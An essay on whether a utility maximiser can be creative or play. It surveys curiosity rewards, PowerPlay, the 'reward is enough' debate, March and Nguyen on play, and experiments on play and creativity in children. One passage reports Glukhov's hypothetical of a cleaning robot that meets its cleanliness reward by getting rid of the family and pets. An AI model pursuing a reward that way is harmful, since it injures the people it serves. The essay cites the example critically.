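|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random screen | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
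| Music box | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 45 |

An agent rewarded for errors gets the most reward from the screen, while one rewarded for improvement gets the most from the music box until the fourth visit, after which it has to look elsewhere.

To choose well, the agent must guess where it will learn something next. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a place full of red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes that contain only noise. After opening some of each, the agent can learn to open the next red box it sees, because it can expect to learn more from an unopened red box than from any box it has already opened. This works only because the unopened red boxes resemble the ones it has opened, so the agent still can't predict whether it would learn anything from a green box.

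A pattern that is too hard for the agent to learn has the same effect as noise. For example, a short program can compute every digit of π, but an agent that only counts how often digits follow one another will predict them no better than by guessing. Whether something is worth exploring therefore depends on what the agent can learn.

Progress is also harder to measure than surprise. An agent guessing coin tosses might get four right out of ten and then six, which looks like learning but is only luck. The 1991 system dealt with this by learning to predict how much its predictor would change in the long run, since noise changed the predictor very little. Testing each new program on the whole history would take longer as the history grew, so practical versions used only part of it.

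Long periods without any progress are a more serious problem. Schmidhuber recalls hundreds of frustrating failures before he found the geometric rules for two of his own drawings. If he had gone by his recent progress, he would have given up. His theory allows for persistence, because the agent tries to maximise all its future learning, not just what it learns next. But after a hundred failures it has to estimate how likely a breakthrough still is, and that estimate may be no better than the beginner's guess about an untried method.

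Designers also have to decide how much learning should count compared with everything else. One simple option is to add the curiosity reward to the outside reward. Suppose an evening's work is worth 10 to the composer, and working out the pattern of buses passing her window would bring a curiosity reward of 15. She would watch the buses. If curiosity counted for only a tenth as much, the buses would be worth 1.5 and she would work. The value of information needs no such weighting, because it measures learning by how much it adds to the utility she already has. A built-in curiosity reward, whether set by a designer or by evolution, is an estimate of how useful learning tends to be. That estimate can be a good one. Schmidhuber reports that in his experiments from 1991 to 2002, agents with curiosity rewards also collected outside rewards considerably faster.

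Like novelty search, a reward for learning does not specify a destination. But novelty search went wrong by exploring the open space outside a maze, whereas an agent rewarded for learning should stop exploring that space once it can predict what happens there.

### Inventing problems to solve

In a later project, Schmidhuber had the agent set its own problems. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, took the idea from babies, who keep inventing small tasks for themselves and lose interest in each as soon as they know how to do it. The agent has a program for solving problems, and it repeats these steps:

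1. Invent a task and a change to the program.
2. Show that the program cannot do the task without the change.
3. Show that the changed program can do the new task and every task already on the list.
4. If both demonstrations succeed, keep the change and add the task to the list. If not, try another task and another change.

The agent accepts the first pair that passes. It starts with pairs that are quick to describe and check, so the new task is roughly the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

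A pianist who practised like this and could already play anything on the white keys might begin with a tune that uses one black key. If learning it also taught her to play tunes with two black keys, those would no longer count as new, and she would have to find another task. She could also look for an easier way to play an old tune, because PowerPlay counts solving an old problem with less time or memory as a new task.

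Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solution together can be much quicker than searching for a solution alone, because the agent is free to pick an easy task. The agent may spend most of its time on the third step, checking that it has not lost old skills, so it tends to favour changes that affect few of the earlier tasks.

PowerPlay is non-optimising in that the agent adopts a goal for a time and then moves on, as the composer did with the kettle. But a fixed rule selects all its goals. Under this rule, the agent takes the first problem that is good enough, as Simon's satisficer would, rather than searching for the most valuable one.

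None of the conditions requires a task to be worth doing. An agent could memorise one short string of digits after another until it ran out of memory, and each string would count as a new achievement. Schmidhuber hopes that the skills an agent picks up will later help it with problems from outside, as children's skills do. That depends on which tasks the agent finds easy to describe and check, which its designers strongly influence.

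### Whether creativity needs a standard

One objection to all these schemes is that creative people break rules, including rules about what counts as success. Some writers on AI reply that the result must still be good by some standard. A string of random notes is surprising, but that doesn't make it creative. They count an idea as creative if the agent would rank it highly once she had it but would have reached it very late, if at all, by searching in her usual order. Making a piece from cut-up recordings of street noise fits this description if the composer would normally have tried almost everything else first and she likes the result.

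They say the same about changes of goal. The composer may give up an opera for a string quartet, or give up instruments altogether, but she has some reason to think the new aim is better. Without a standard for comparing aims, she would have no reason to change.

*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) builds a similar requirement into its definitions. It describes agents that learn from rewards in terms of Boden's theory, and distinguishes changing an agent's space of ideas from changing how the agent searches that space. Either change counts as transformational creativity only if it gives the agent access to new things that are valuable by an unchanged standard. The paper also distinguishes several ways to fail: the agent's search method may never reach anything valuable, its space of ideas may contain nothing valuable, or the wider range of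 ideas from which that space is drawn may contain nothing valuable. Searching the same space more cleverly helps only in the first case.

It seems right that a creative product has to meet some standard, but that standard may be a poor guide during the search, as the attempts to breed Picbreeder's pictures a second time showed. The standard also doesn't have to stay the same throughout an agent's life. Callard's student judges music by a standard she is still acquiring. She may need some reason for each change in what she values, but it doesn't follow that all these reasons come from one utility function.

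### Whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose the much broader hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. An agent rewarded only for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help it, or even found a company.

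Silver and colleagues think that a simple reward in a complicated world would produce all these abilities without anyone having to reward them separately, and that many different rewards would work. They anticipate the objection that this raises the triviality problem again, with rewards in place of utilities, and say their claim is much stronger. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all of them together and discovered new opening sequences.

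The hypothesis is about what an agent learns when it tries to get more reward, and does not say that the agent calculates expected utilities. Silver and colleagues accept that the reward an agent uses internally may differ from the one its designers care about, so a pebble collector could have a built-in curiosity reward if that led to more pebbles. They do not guarantee how quickly any of this would happen.

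"Reward Is Enough" mentions creativity only in passing, as one of several abilities that readers might try to explain in the same way. Its closest approach to an argument about creativity is the claim that a system trained only on records of human behaviour may be limited to what people already do, while one that acts in the world can find new behaviour that earns more reward. AlphaZero's openings support this claim for a board game, where winning is clearly defined. The paper doesn't show how a reward would guide an agent that had to decide what was worth making.

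### Explaining too little and too much

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that a single reward explains too little. Silver and colleagues had argued that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn social skills to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that the robot could instead get rid of the children, their parents, the pets and the crockery. People would have to add rules to prevent this, and he thinks those rules bring in human intelligence from outside. His example shows that cleanliness is a bad thing to reward on its own, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because the robot would still need many abilities to get rid of the family.

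Glukhov's argument about invention is more relevant to original thought. Suppose a sender wants to protect four bits of data so that the receiver can correct any single error. She could send each bit three times and let the receiver go with the majority, which takes 12 bits. Or she could send the four bits once with three check bits, each calculated from several of the data bits, which takes 7. Glukhov says that choosing the best number of repetitions is optimisation, but that thinking of check bits was an invention. He says no agent trained to maximise a single reward could have come up with them.

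He is right about an agent that can only vary the number of repetitions. But each of the sixteen four-bit messages needs its own seven-bit string, and there are about 10^20 ways to choose sixteen such strings. An agent that could search those choices would have the clever code as an option, and a reward for correcting errors with few bits would favour it. The two agents differ in the range of options they start with, so the example is better evidence that somebody has to think of the right options than that rewards cannot lead to inventions.

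Glukhov comes closest to saying that reward explains too much when he discusses entrepreneurs. He thinks the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If the reward is money, innovators are not maximising it. One could add a sense of calling, personal fulfilment and every other possible motive to the reward, but then, he argues, nobody could tell what innovators were maximising or how they knew they were doing it. This is the triviality problem, and it affects any account that adds a love of discovery to the reward only after someone has made a discovery.

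Schmidhuber's theory does better here because his formula fixes the reward in advance. He suggests asking people to predict sequences with hidden patterns and to rate how rewarding they find the task as they improve. If he is right, the ratings should be highest when the predictions are improving fastest, and fall once the predictions are perfect or stop improving. A listener who still loved a tune long after she knew every note would seem to count against the theory. But he says that people may enjoy a song for other reasons, such as the memory of a first kiss, so an experimenter would need to rule those out without assuming that the theory is true.

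## Whether a maximiser could play

Schmidhuber's curious agent always works for a reward, even when it explores for no outside purpose. Other writers, by contrast, describe people at play as setting their usual goals aside, either to look for better ones or to enjoy pursuing a goal that hardly matters to them. A maximiser judges every option by its utility function, so it may seem unable to set its goals aside in this way.

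### Relaxing the rules to find new goals

The organisation theorist James March wrote "The Technology of Foolishness" in 1971. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness* summarises three articles of faith that he found in modern society:

1. Purposes come first. People begin with goals, choose by them, and can explain their actions only in terms of them.
2. People should be consistent. Their actions should fit their beliefs and their roles in families, firms and communities.
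3. People should be rational. They should decide by working out the probable effects of each course of action, without relying on intuition, tradition or faith.

These loosely match the three kinds of maximiser. A person whose purposes always come first resembles a single-goal maximiser, one whose choices are all consistent resembles an as-if maximiser, and one who works out the effects of every action resembles a calculating maximiser.

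March thought these beliefs had served people well, but they don't help anyone who has yet to find out what to want. Parents help a five-year-old get what he wants, but they also give him new experiences because they expect these to improve his wants. March saw no reason for this to stop when people grow up. He suggested that adults treat their goals as hypotheses and sometimes do things without a good reason.

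*Towards a Technology of Foolishness* (Jacobs and Statler, 2004) quotes March's definition of play as a "deliberate, temporary relaxation of rules in order to explore the possibilities of alternative rules". A composer might spend a week writing as if nothing mattered except making children laugh. March expected such a week to end with a return to reason, when the composer would either drop the new goal or fit it sensibly among her old ones.

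Jacobs and Statler describe a European telephone company that tried something similar after a state-owned competitor bought it. Its strategy team no longer knew what the company stood for, and market analyses and financial projections had not helped. In 2001 the team spent two days with more than 3,000 toy construction pieces. Each member built a model of the company. Then they built one together, added models of its competitors around it, and tried out possible futures by moving the pieces. The case shows how such an exercise works, but a single workshop can't show that toys are better than projections.

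The company arranged this play because it hoped to benefit from it. March came to describe foolishness in a similar way. In 2007, according to Managing Research Library's *mechanisms of variation*, he listed it with brainstorming, devil's advocacy and weak memories as ways to increase variety deliberately. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020), a review of his career, concludes that organisations need both careful procedures and sensible foolishness, partly because their goals are unstable and inconsistent. If a company can have a policy of occasional foolishness, perhaps a maximiser can too.

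### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

March's players look for new goals, but most games already supply one. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes playing because you want to win from striving play, in which you try to win because you want the struggle. A chess player who cared only about winning would be happy with weak opponents, whereas a striving player looks for someone as good as she is, even though she will lose more often.

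The Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023) mentions Nguyen's view that people can try sincerely for something they don't really care about, as they do in what he calls stupid games. In Twister, players stretch their hands and feet across a mat of coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the fun part, but only if everyone is trying to stay up, so a player who collapses on purpose spoils it. Each player therefore has to aim at staying up, although what she values is the comedy of failing.

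Nguyen calls an aim like staying up a disposable end, because the player can drop it afterwards without harming anything she lastingly cares about. The philosopher Camp points out that people often take up one activity for the sake of something else, such as knitting or kickboxing for health or company. Camp notes that Nguyen thinks striving play often also requires the player to stop thinking about why she is playing and, for a while, to care about winning almost as if it mattered for its own sake.

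Millgram, who argued that people learn from experience what matters, criticises Nguyen's account in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*. As Nguyen reports the objection, games settle their goals and permitted moves in advance, whereas in life people have to work out what their goals are. Nguyen's players therefore differ from March's, since a game like Twister won't teach them what to want. This also makes Nguyen's kind of play easier for a maximiser, because an agent that never revised its utility function could still take up a disposable end and drop it afterwards.

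People do not always set such ends aside. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen describes value capture, in which an institution offers someone a simplified, usually numerical version of her values and she comes to base her decisions on the numbers. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) recounts how this happened to him as a graduate student. Philosophers rank departments and journals by prestige, and he put his energy into climbing the rankings instead of working on the questions he cared about. He became so bored that he nearly gave up philosophy, and he recovered by writing about games.

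A ranking and a game score are both numbers people try to raise, but a player normally stops caring about her score when the game ends. The composer may start by counting listeners to see whether people like her music and end up writing whatever raises the count. This is an argument against maximising a crude measure. A maximiser whose utility function captured everything she valued would not have this problem, though few people could write such a function down. Nguyen accepts that measures have benefits as well as drawbacks. For example, public measures help outsiders check on experts, but they can also make experts pursue better scores instead of using their judgement.

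### Play as insurance against bad beliefs

Nguyen (2022), in *Playfulness Versus Epistemic Traps*, also argues that play helps people think. He defines intellectual playfulness as a disposition to try out new perspectives for fun, and he sees it as insurance against "epistemic traps", belief systems that keep people from seeing or accepting good evidence against those beliefs.

One example is an echo chamber, a community that teaches its members to distrust everyone outside it. Its leader might predict that outsiders will attack him with false evidence. When outsiders do criticise him, his prediction has come true, so his followers trust him more, even if they are thinking hard.

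Suppose the composer's teachers convinced her that only people who can't write a tune make electronic music, and that only critics with no ear praise it. If she reads a glowing review of an electronic piece, she concludes that the critic has no ear. Being open-minded may not help her, because even if she examines one of these beliefs honestly, she will judge it by the others, which all support it. Nguyen compares this to inspecting the planks of a boat one at a time while standing on the rest. To escape these beliefs, she would have to listen for a while the way someone who loves this music listens.

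She is unlikely to do that in the hope of learning the truth, because people looking for the truth try the ideas that seem most likely to be true, and her teachers have made this one seem absurd. She could still try it for fun, which doesn't require finding it plausible first. Nguyen has noticed that his students tend to reject a strange philosophical theory at once when he presents it as possibly true. When he presents it as elegant or fun, they think with it for a while and often find that it explains more than they expected.

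He compares the benefit to escaping a local optimum, as novelty search does. He cites Currie, who thinks inquirers should sometimes wander at random and uses "creativity" to mean the tendency to do this a reasonable amount.

Playfulness can also lead people into traps. Nguyen says it helps those who can recognise the better of two belief systems after exploring both properly. Someone who falls for any neat explanation might be safer not exploring. Playful people also tend to skip ideas that are true but dull, so he recommends having other reasons to explore too, such as curiosity and empathy. He describes a plausible way for play to help, but his classroom observations don't measure how often it does.

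### If play pays

Suppose that play does have such benefits. Someone who thinks that a maximiser can do everything worthwhile could then argue as follows:

1. Either playing adds to expected utility or it doesn't.
2. If it does, a maximiser will play, so play is no exception to maximising.
3. If it doesn't, creativity gives us no reason to value play.

The argument is easy to accept for an agent that likes playing. In a passage reproduced in The Marginalian (2026), Suits treats taking part in a game as one of the goals people have, like wealth or glory. The composer who gave an afternoon at the synthesiser a utility of 15 had such a goal. To make the problem harder, suppose from now on that her utility function counts only the music she produces, and not any enjoyment she gets from playing.

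The third premise needs a qualification, because play might benefit other people. If a thousand composers play and one of them discovers a new kind of music, music as a whole may be better off even though most of the composers have slightly less to show for their time. Someone who cared about music in general would then have a reason to value play for the sake of creativity, but a composer who counted only her own work would not.

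The main weakness is in the second premise, which does not distinguish between choosing an activity for its benefits and doing it for its benefits. Play can have benefits, but they can't be the player's reason for playing. In Nguyen's example, playful dancing may make someone fitter, but if she dances mainly to get fit, she isn't playing. A miserable boxer who fights only for the money is taking part in a game, but he isn't playing either. An opponent can therefore argue that only those who really play get the benefits of play, and that a maximiser can't really play.

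### Benefits nobody can foresee

The unpredictability of play does not resolve the dilemma, because a maximiser could include play in her calculations even if nobody can foresee what it will lead to. The composer can estimate from her past surprises how often playing leads to something valuable, and how valuable it is.

The reply is stronger when the estimate comes from the beliefs that need correcting. Suppose an hour with electronic music has a 10% chance of giving her an idea worth 150, so its expected utility is 15, while an hour of ordinary work is worth 10. Because of her teachers, she puts the chance at 0.1%. The hour with electronic music then seems worth 0.15, so she chooses work every time she makes this comparison and never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

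A maximiser who knew about such traps could prepare for them by making a habit of playing with whatever amuses her. But the habit would protect her only if she kept to it without checking each week whether it was still worthwhile. Once she believed her teachers, she would conclude from such a check that she should stop.

Nguyen considers the objection that a rational person could make herself wander at random. He doubts that people can do this well, because it is hard to imagine someone who cares only about the truth carefully exploring a completely implausible position. It would be better to build a limited being that enjoyed such wandering for its own sake. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Schmidtz, who says that an agent that loves food and sex for their own sake will survive and reproduce better than one that values them only as means to survival and reproduction.

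This argument depends on human motivation. A machine that doesn't get bored could work through a schedule of unlikely ideas and examine each one thoroughly. Nguyen also accepts that there are other ways to get people to explore, such as an institution that rewards publishing new ideas whether or not they are likely to be true. That counts against the premise that only play supplies enough unguided variation.

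### Benefits that come only to those not seeking them

Another reply is that some benefits come only to people who are not trying to get them. In *States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of a 1983 book, the social theorist Jon Elster defines such states as ones that can arise only as by-products of actions people take for other ends, because trying to bring them about prevents them. Spontaneity is one of his examples. A man who tries hard to be spontaneous at a party will be watching himself, which spontaneous people don't do.

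Elster thought it a mistake to assume that someone must have produced such a state on purpose. The defender of maximising makes a similar mistake if she infers from the benefits of play that people must be playing to get them.

Nguyen suggests that some of what we gain from thinking is like this. He found that when he was rock climbing, the more desperately he wanted to complete a climb of the next grade, the worse he climbed. A friend who climbed far better told him to savour the movement, and when he did, his climbing improved. He thinks that pleasure draws attention to detail, and hard climbs depend on small adjustments. People could force themselves to attend as closely, but it would take much more effort.

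People also notice more about an object when they attend to it without a purpose. A cook who picks up a whisk notices its grip and whether its shape is right for beating eggs. Someone playing with it may notice the odd noise it makes and how it vibrates when struck, and realise that a baby would love it. A composer might notice that it would make a good percussion instrument.

Originality can also come from deliberate effort. De Mestral spent about eight years trying to turn burrs into a fastener. He had to notice the burrs first, and perhaps he would not have done so if he had spent that day looking for a fastener. The by-product claim is more plausible for the relaxed attention that helps people notice things than for creative work as a whole.

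Even then, people can arrange to get things that they can't get by trying for them directly. Straining to fall asleep keeps people awake, but they can dim the lights, put their phones away and read something dull. Similarly, people who invite friends over for Twister decide to have fun, and they have it by forgetting about that decision and trying not to fall over. If a maximiser can do this too, she can get things that come only as by-products of pursuing something else.

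### Motives that do not aim at the goal

Indirect maximising means serving a goal by adopting habits or motives that do not aim at it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a writer called Kate who believes that what is best for her is to be as happy as possible. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as they can be, and because she cares so much, she loves her work. Sometimes she works until she collapses and is depressed for a while, when she would have been happier if she had stopped earlier. But she would stop earlier only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. So by her theory, she should keep a desire that sometimes makes her do what is worse for her.

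In another of Parfit's examples, which covers a much shorter time, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a few minutes. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was the most sensible thing the man could have done, even though he behaves absurdly while it lasts.

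Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should believe some other theory instead. For example, if believing that only happiness matters made people unhappy, then by that theory's standard they should stop believing it. Parfit does not think this would show that the theory was false, because a theory can be right about what people should want to happen even if thinking about something else would better bring it about. Nguyen uses the term a little differently, for ends that people can't reach by pursuing them directly. He gives the example of the pleasures of love, which depend on unselfish devotion to another person.

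The last reply to the dilemma is that the indirect maximiser is only pretending to play, because she isn't absorbed in it if she is always ready to stop as soon as her calculations change. The philosopher Peter Railton addressed a similar worry about love in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His character Juan thinks that whether an act is right depends on how much good it does overall. When a friend asks why he is so attentive to his wife, Linda, Juan says that he loves her. He means it, and he looks after her out of love, without calculating the benefits. But he would try to change if he came to believe that living like this did more harm than good.

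Railton accepts that Juan's love will sometimes lead him to act in ways that are not for the best. Juan can still keep that love if the motives he could have in its place would lead to worse results overall. Similarly, the best chess program for a small machine makes some bad moves, because the other programs the machine could run would play worse overall.

Being ready to stop is also different from checking whether to stop. People with a smoke alarm can forget about fire, though they would leave the house if the alarm went off. A father playing hide-and-seek would stop if his daughter cut her knee, and nobody would conclude that he had never been playing. Nguyen treats this readiness to stop as part of being playful. A playful person commits fully to the rules of a game but gives them up easily afterwards, whereas someone who could not give them up would be taking the game too seriously.

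The reply does succeed against an agent that would stop playing for any small gain, because such an agent would have to keep comparing play with its other options. If comparing spoils play, a maximiser that wants the benefits of play has to arrange to stop comparing for a while.

### Handing over an hour

Suppose the composer, whose utility function still counts only the music she produces, has a free hour.

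- Working on her commission is worth 5 per half-hour.
- One evening in five, a client rings at the half-hour with an urgent request that makes work worth 10 for the remaining half-hour.
- If she plays with the synthesiser and forgets about the commission, each half-hour has a 5% chance of giving her a sound worth 150, so it is worth 7.5.
- If she tinkers with it but keeps asking whether each sound will be useful, she gives up on the strange ones too early. The chance drops to 2%, and a half-hour is worth 3.

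She has to leave her phone on to hear the client call, and she can't forget about work while it is on. If the client calls while she is tinkering, she switches to work.

| Plan for the hour | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work, phone on | 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 | 11 |
| Tinker, phone on | 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 | 7.4 |
| Play, phone off | 7.5 + 7.5 | 15 |

She sets an alarm for the end of the hour, switches off her phone and plays. When the alarm goes off, she listens to what she recorded and judges it by her usual standard. If she could be absorbed in play and still answer the client, the hour would be worth 7.5 + 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 15.5. She therefore loses 0.5 on average by missing the calls, but to take them she would have to leave her phone on, and then the best she could do is 11.

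The result depends on the gap between 5% and 2%. If checking did no harm, she could leave the phone on, watch for useful sounds and get the full 15.5 without playing. Experiments are needed to measure how much checking harms people's creative work. A machine might avoid the problem by having one part run a search that ignored the goal while another part answered the phone. It is unclear whether that would count as play, since the exploring part might do nothing for its own sake, and the part that started it would be working throughout.

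Whether the composer is still a pure maximiser depends on the reading.

If her options are plans for whole hours, she is still an as-if maximiser, because she chooses the plan that is best for her music and would choose differently if the numbers changed. But at one point during the hour she drops a sound that would have suited the commission, because a sillier one makes her laugh. If she knew which sound was more useful, no utility function that counts only her music fits that choice. A function that also gave some weight to laughter might fit it, but that would not be the function she used to choose the plan.

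She is a calculating maximiser before and after the hour of play, but not during it. If a pure calculating maximiser has to calculate every choice, she isn't one. But she couldn't have been one even without play, because calculating every choice would include calculating how to decide, which leads to a regress.

In the strict sense, she isn't a single-goal maximiser either, because her utility function would have to govern every process in her, and for an hour it doesn't govern one of them. In a looser sense, she still has a single goal. She started the hour and set the alarm because of it, and she uses it to choose which recordings to keep. The wrapper that nostalgebraist described could work like this, with play as one more ability it can switch on.

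Even in the looser sense, she has a single goal only if it stays the same through the hour of play. Striving play doesn't threaten it, because she can drop the aim of making the synthesiser sound like a kettle as soon as the alarm goes off. But the play that March had in mind might change what she cares about. Suppose that during the hour she starts to care about making children laugh, which she had never valued before. If she accepts this as a new goal, she is no longer a single-goal maximiser. She can remain one by asking only whether funny music will help her produce more of what she already valued, but then she refuses to learn from the hour what else might be worth wanting.

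## Experiments on play, reward and creativity in people

The composer's hour of play was worth more than an hour of work only because checking each sound for usefulness cut her chance of finding a good one from 5% to 2%. Those figures were illustrative, but psychologists have studied whether real people have more ideas after playing, and fewer when they work for a reward.

### What children do when they play

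Young children often explore sensibly. Eleven-month-olds who see an object apparently pass through a solid wall tend to bang it, and those who see one float in mid-air tend to drop it. But children also go down slides backwards and blow peas off their plates. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether this kind of needless effort distinguishes play from other activity.

Twenty-four children, aged three to six, first saw three stories in which two characters did the same job, one efficiently and the other inefficiently. In one story, a character picked up sticks from the ground for a campfire while another jumped for sticks in a tree. When the experimenter asked who was playing, fourteen children chose the inefficient character in all three stories and nine chose it in two. This result is only suggestive, because the inefficient characters were also more eye-catching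 and the experimenter knew the expected answer.

Next, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched things themselves. Each child was asked to help in one room and invited to play a game in another. One room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet, and a child could walk straight across to it. The other had pencils in a cup within easy reach and more on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them.

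In a third experiment, children searched for a ball they needed for a ramp toy. The ball was equally likely to be in a drawer that stood by itself or somewhere in a set of twelve. A child who starts with the single drawer finds the ball at once half the time and otherwise needs 6.5 more drawers on average, so she opens an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 4.25 drawers. If she starts with the twelve, the average is 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 13 = 9.75. A similar task used one toy with two buttons and another with eight. Each child did the useful search with either the drawers or the buttons, then played hide-and-seek with the other materials and chose whether to use the small set or the large one.

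This is how many children chose the costlier option:

| Experiment | Age | When the task was useful | When it was play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 4–5 | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Searching | 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, repeated | 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, repeated | 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

In the repeated experiment, 21 of the 30 older children who chose to play with the larger set said that the smaller one would be easier if they really wanted to find the target. The three-year-olds' choices did not differ significantly between work and play, and only 12 of the 29 could say which search was easier.

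Once the children had chosen the harder way, most were efficient. All thirteen who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and eleven of the twelve who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral. (One went round it five times.) Of the 22 children who had to try several buttons on the larger toy, 18 pressed them in order.

This behaviour is non-optimising in two of the senses distinguished at the start, because the children took on arbitrary aims and used deliberately inefficient means. But it was hardly ever aimless. The children varied the problem and then solved it methodically, which is a problem for the argument that original thought needs play because play supplies unguided variation.

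The experiments may exaggerate how much children like extra effort. Many things in the rooms encouraged it, and the instructions mentioned a game. Hide-and-seek with a single drawer also ends almost immediately, so any child who wanted a game had a good reason to choose the twelve drawers. Chu and Schulz think the pleasure may come from raising or lowering the usual costs or rewards. They predict that children would run faster down a hallway for 30 made-up "balloop points" than for a part needed to mend a toy, but have not tested this.

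They describe children at play as replacing their normal utility function with one of their own, but the children's choices alone can't show that. A child could have the same utility function throughout, one that assigns value to walking round a spiral during a game and none while an adult is waiting for a pencil. She would still be an as-if maximiser, like Jones, who wanted to reach C without going through B.

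Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that adults and children stick with a goal they have chosen even when an easier one is available. This result is harder to fit to a utility function that depends only on outcomes. If choosing a goal makes it more valuable, the function must also take account of how the agent came to have that goal.

### How a pointless goal might help

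Gareth Wild, an Englishman, set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park, though he had nothing to gain from it. Anyone who adopts this goal needs a way to label the spaces and keep a record, and soon has to think about which spaces are hardest to get and when they are likely to be free. The vaguer aim of having an interesting thought about car parks would not lead to any of these questions.

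*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) proposes that even foolish or impossible goals help people think in this way. A goal contains information about what would count as a solution, so a person can use it to judge plans and hypotheses before she has any evidence about them. Other people can also adopt the plans without sharing the goal. If Wild had worked out a good way to predict when parking spaces become free, a driver with no interest in his project could use it.

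Chu's thesis has some evidence that having a question helps people build ideas they have no evidence for. Adults and children endorsed speculative explanations, even implausible ones, because they judged a new proposal mainly by how well it answered their question. This doesn't show whether the ideas are any good.

Chu and Schulz suggest that people enjoy the thinking itself, whether or not they learn from it, whereas in Schmidhuber's theory the reward comes from learning. They also think that someone who explored only where she expected to gain information would miss whatever she had no reason to expect. Inventing an odd problem leads her to explore in ways she would not otherwise try. They reject random behaviour as the explanation because it is unlikely to teach anyone much in a world with endless possibilities and few rewards.

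They call these ideas speculative, and their experiments did not measure whether the children who took the spiral later had more ideas than those who walked straight to the stickers. An older series of experiments measured something similar.

### Counting uses for a paper clip

In the usual test of creativity, people name as many uses as they can for a common object. The test comes from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction between convergent thinking, which means finding the one right answer, and divergent thinking, which means producing many answers. Saying that a brick is for building walls is convergent, while adding that it could prop open a door or be ground up for red paint is divergent.

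In *Effects of Play on Associative Fluency in Preschool-Aged Children* (1973), Jeffrey Dansky and Irwin Silverman gave some children everyday objects, such as paper clips and matchboxes, to play with freely. A second group copied what an adult did with the objects, and a third group coloured. The children who had played then named more unusual uses for the objects than either of the other groups. In a second study (1975), children who had played with one set of objects also named more uses for different objects, which suggested that play had put them in an inventive frame of mind as well as teaching them about particular objects.

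Truhon (1978) examined the finding further in a doctoral dissertation, *Play and Creativity*. To find out which part of play mattered, Dansky (1980), in *Make-Believe*, observed 96 preschoolers and sorted them by whether they engaged in make-believe. Each child then had a session of free play, imitation or problem solving before the test of uses. Free play helped only the children who engaged in make-believe, which suggested that handling objects freely was not enough to help.

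Peter Smith and Susan Whitney noticed that in the early experiments, the tester often knew which children had played. The tester decides how warmly to ask "Anything else?" and how long to wait before moving on. If she gave a few extra seconds to the children she expected to do well, she could produce the whole effect without noticing. In *Play and Associative Fluency* (1987), Smith and Whitney repeated the comparison with a tester who did not know what each child had been doing. The children who had played did no better than the others.

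In 1976 Kathy Sylva, Jerome Bruner and Paul Genova reported that preschoolers who had played with sticks and clamps were about as good at joining them to reach a piece of chalk as children who had seen an adult demonstrate the method. The advantage of play in problem solving also disappeared when Tony Simon and Peter Smith later took more care to keep the tester from influencing the children.

These failures remove most of the support that the original results seemed to give for an effect of play, because the two sets of experiments differ in the very thing that would create a false effect. They do not prove that play has no effect, since a few minutes with some paper clips is very little play, and an experiment on preschoolers can easily miss a modest benefit.

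In *Influence of play on creative thinking*, Berretta and Privette tested 184 fourth-grade children after art, drama and playground activities, some flexible and others highly structured. Children scored significantly higher on the widely used Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking after the flexible activities. Both groups played, so the result is evidence about how much freedom players should have, but little evidence about whether they would have done worse after a lesson. It also qualifies the idea, from the discussion of Budd and Scarfe's jigsaw, that constraints help creativity. The children in Chu and Schulz's experiments chose their own constraints, whereas an adult usually sets the constraints in structured activities.

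### Three ways play and creativity could be linked

Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on pretend play in *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (2013). They compared three possibilities:

1. Pretend play is crucial, so children who don't do it will not develop fully.
2. It is one of several routes to the same result. A child who did little pretending could get there through, say, stories or conversation.
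3. It is a by-product. Something else, such as an attentive parent or a quick mind, makes children both pretend more and develop better.

Lillard and colleagues found that the sound correlational studies of creativity had inconsistent results, and that the positive experimental results were not replicated when testers did not know which group each child was in. Some of the good studies supported the third possibility. Lillard and colleagues drew similar conclusions about intelligence, and found no compelling evidence that pretend play helps with problem solving.

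Silverman, who had run the original experiment with Dansky, defended the link in a 2016 article, arguing that the review had judged the experiments too harshly. Even if Silverman is right that pretending makes children more inventive, it could be just one of several ways to do so, whereas the argument about original thought depends on it being the only way that is good enough.

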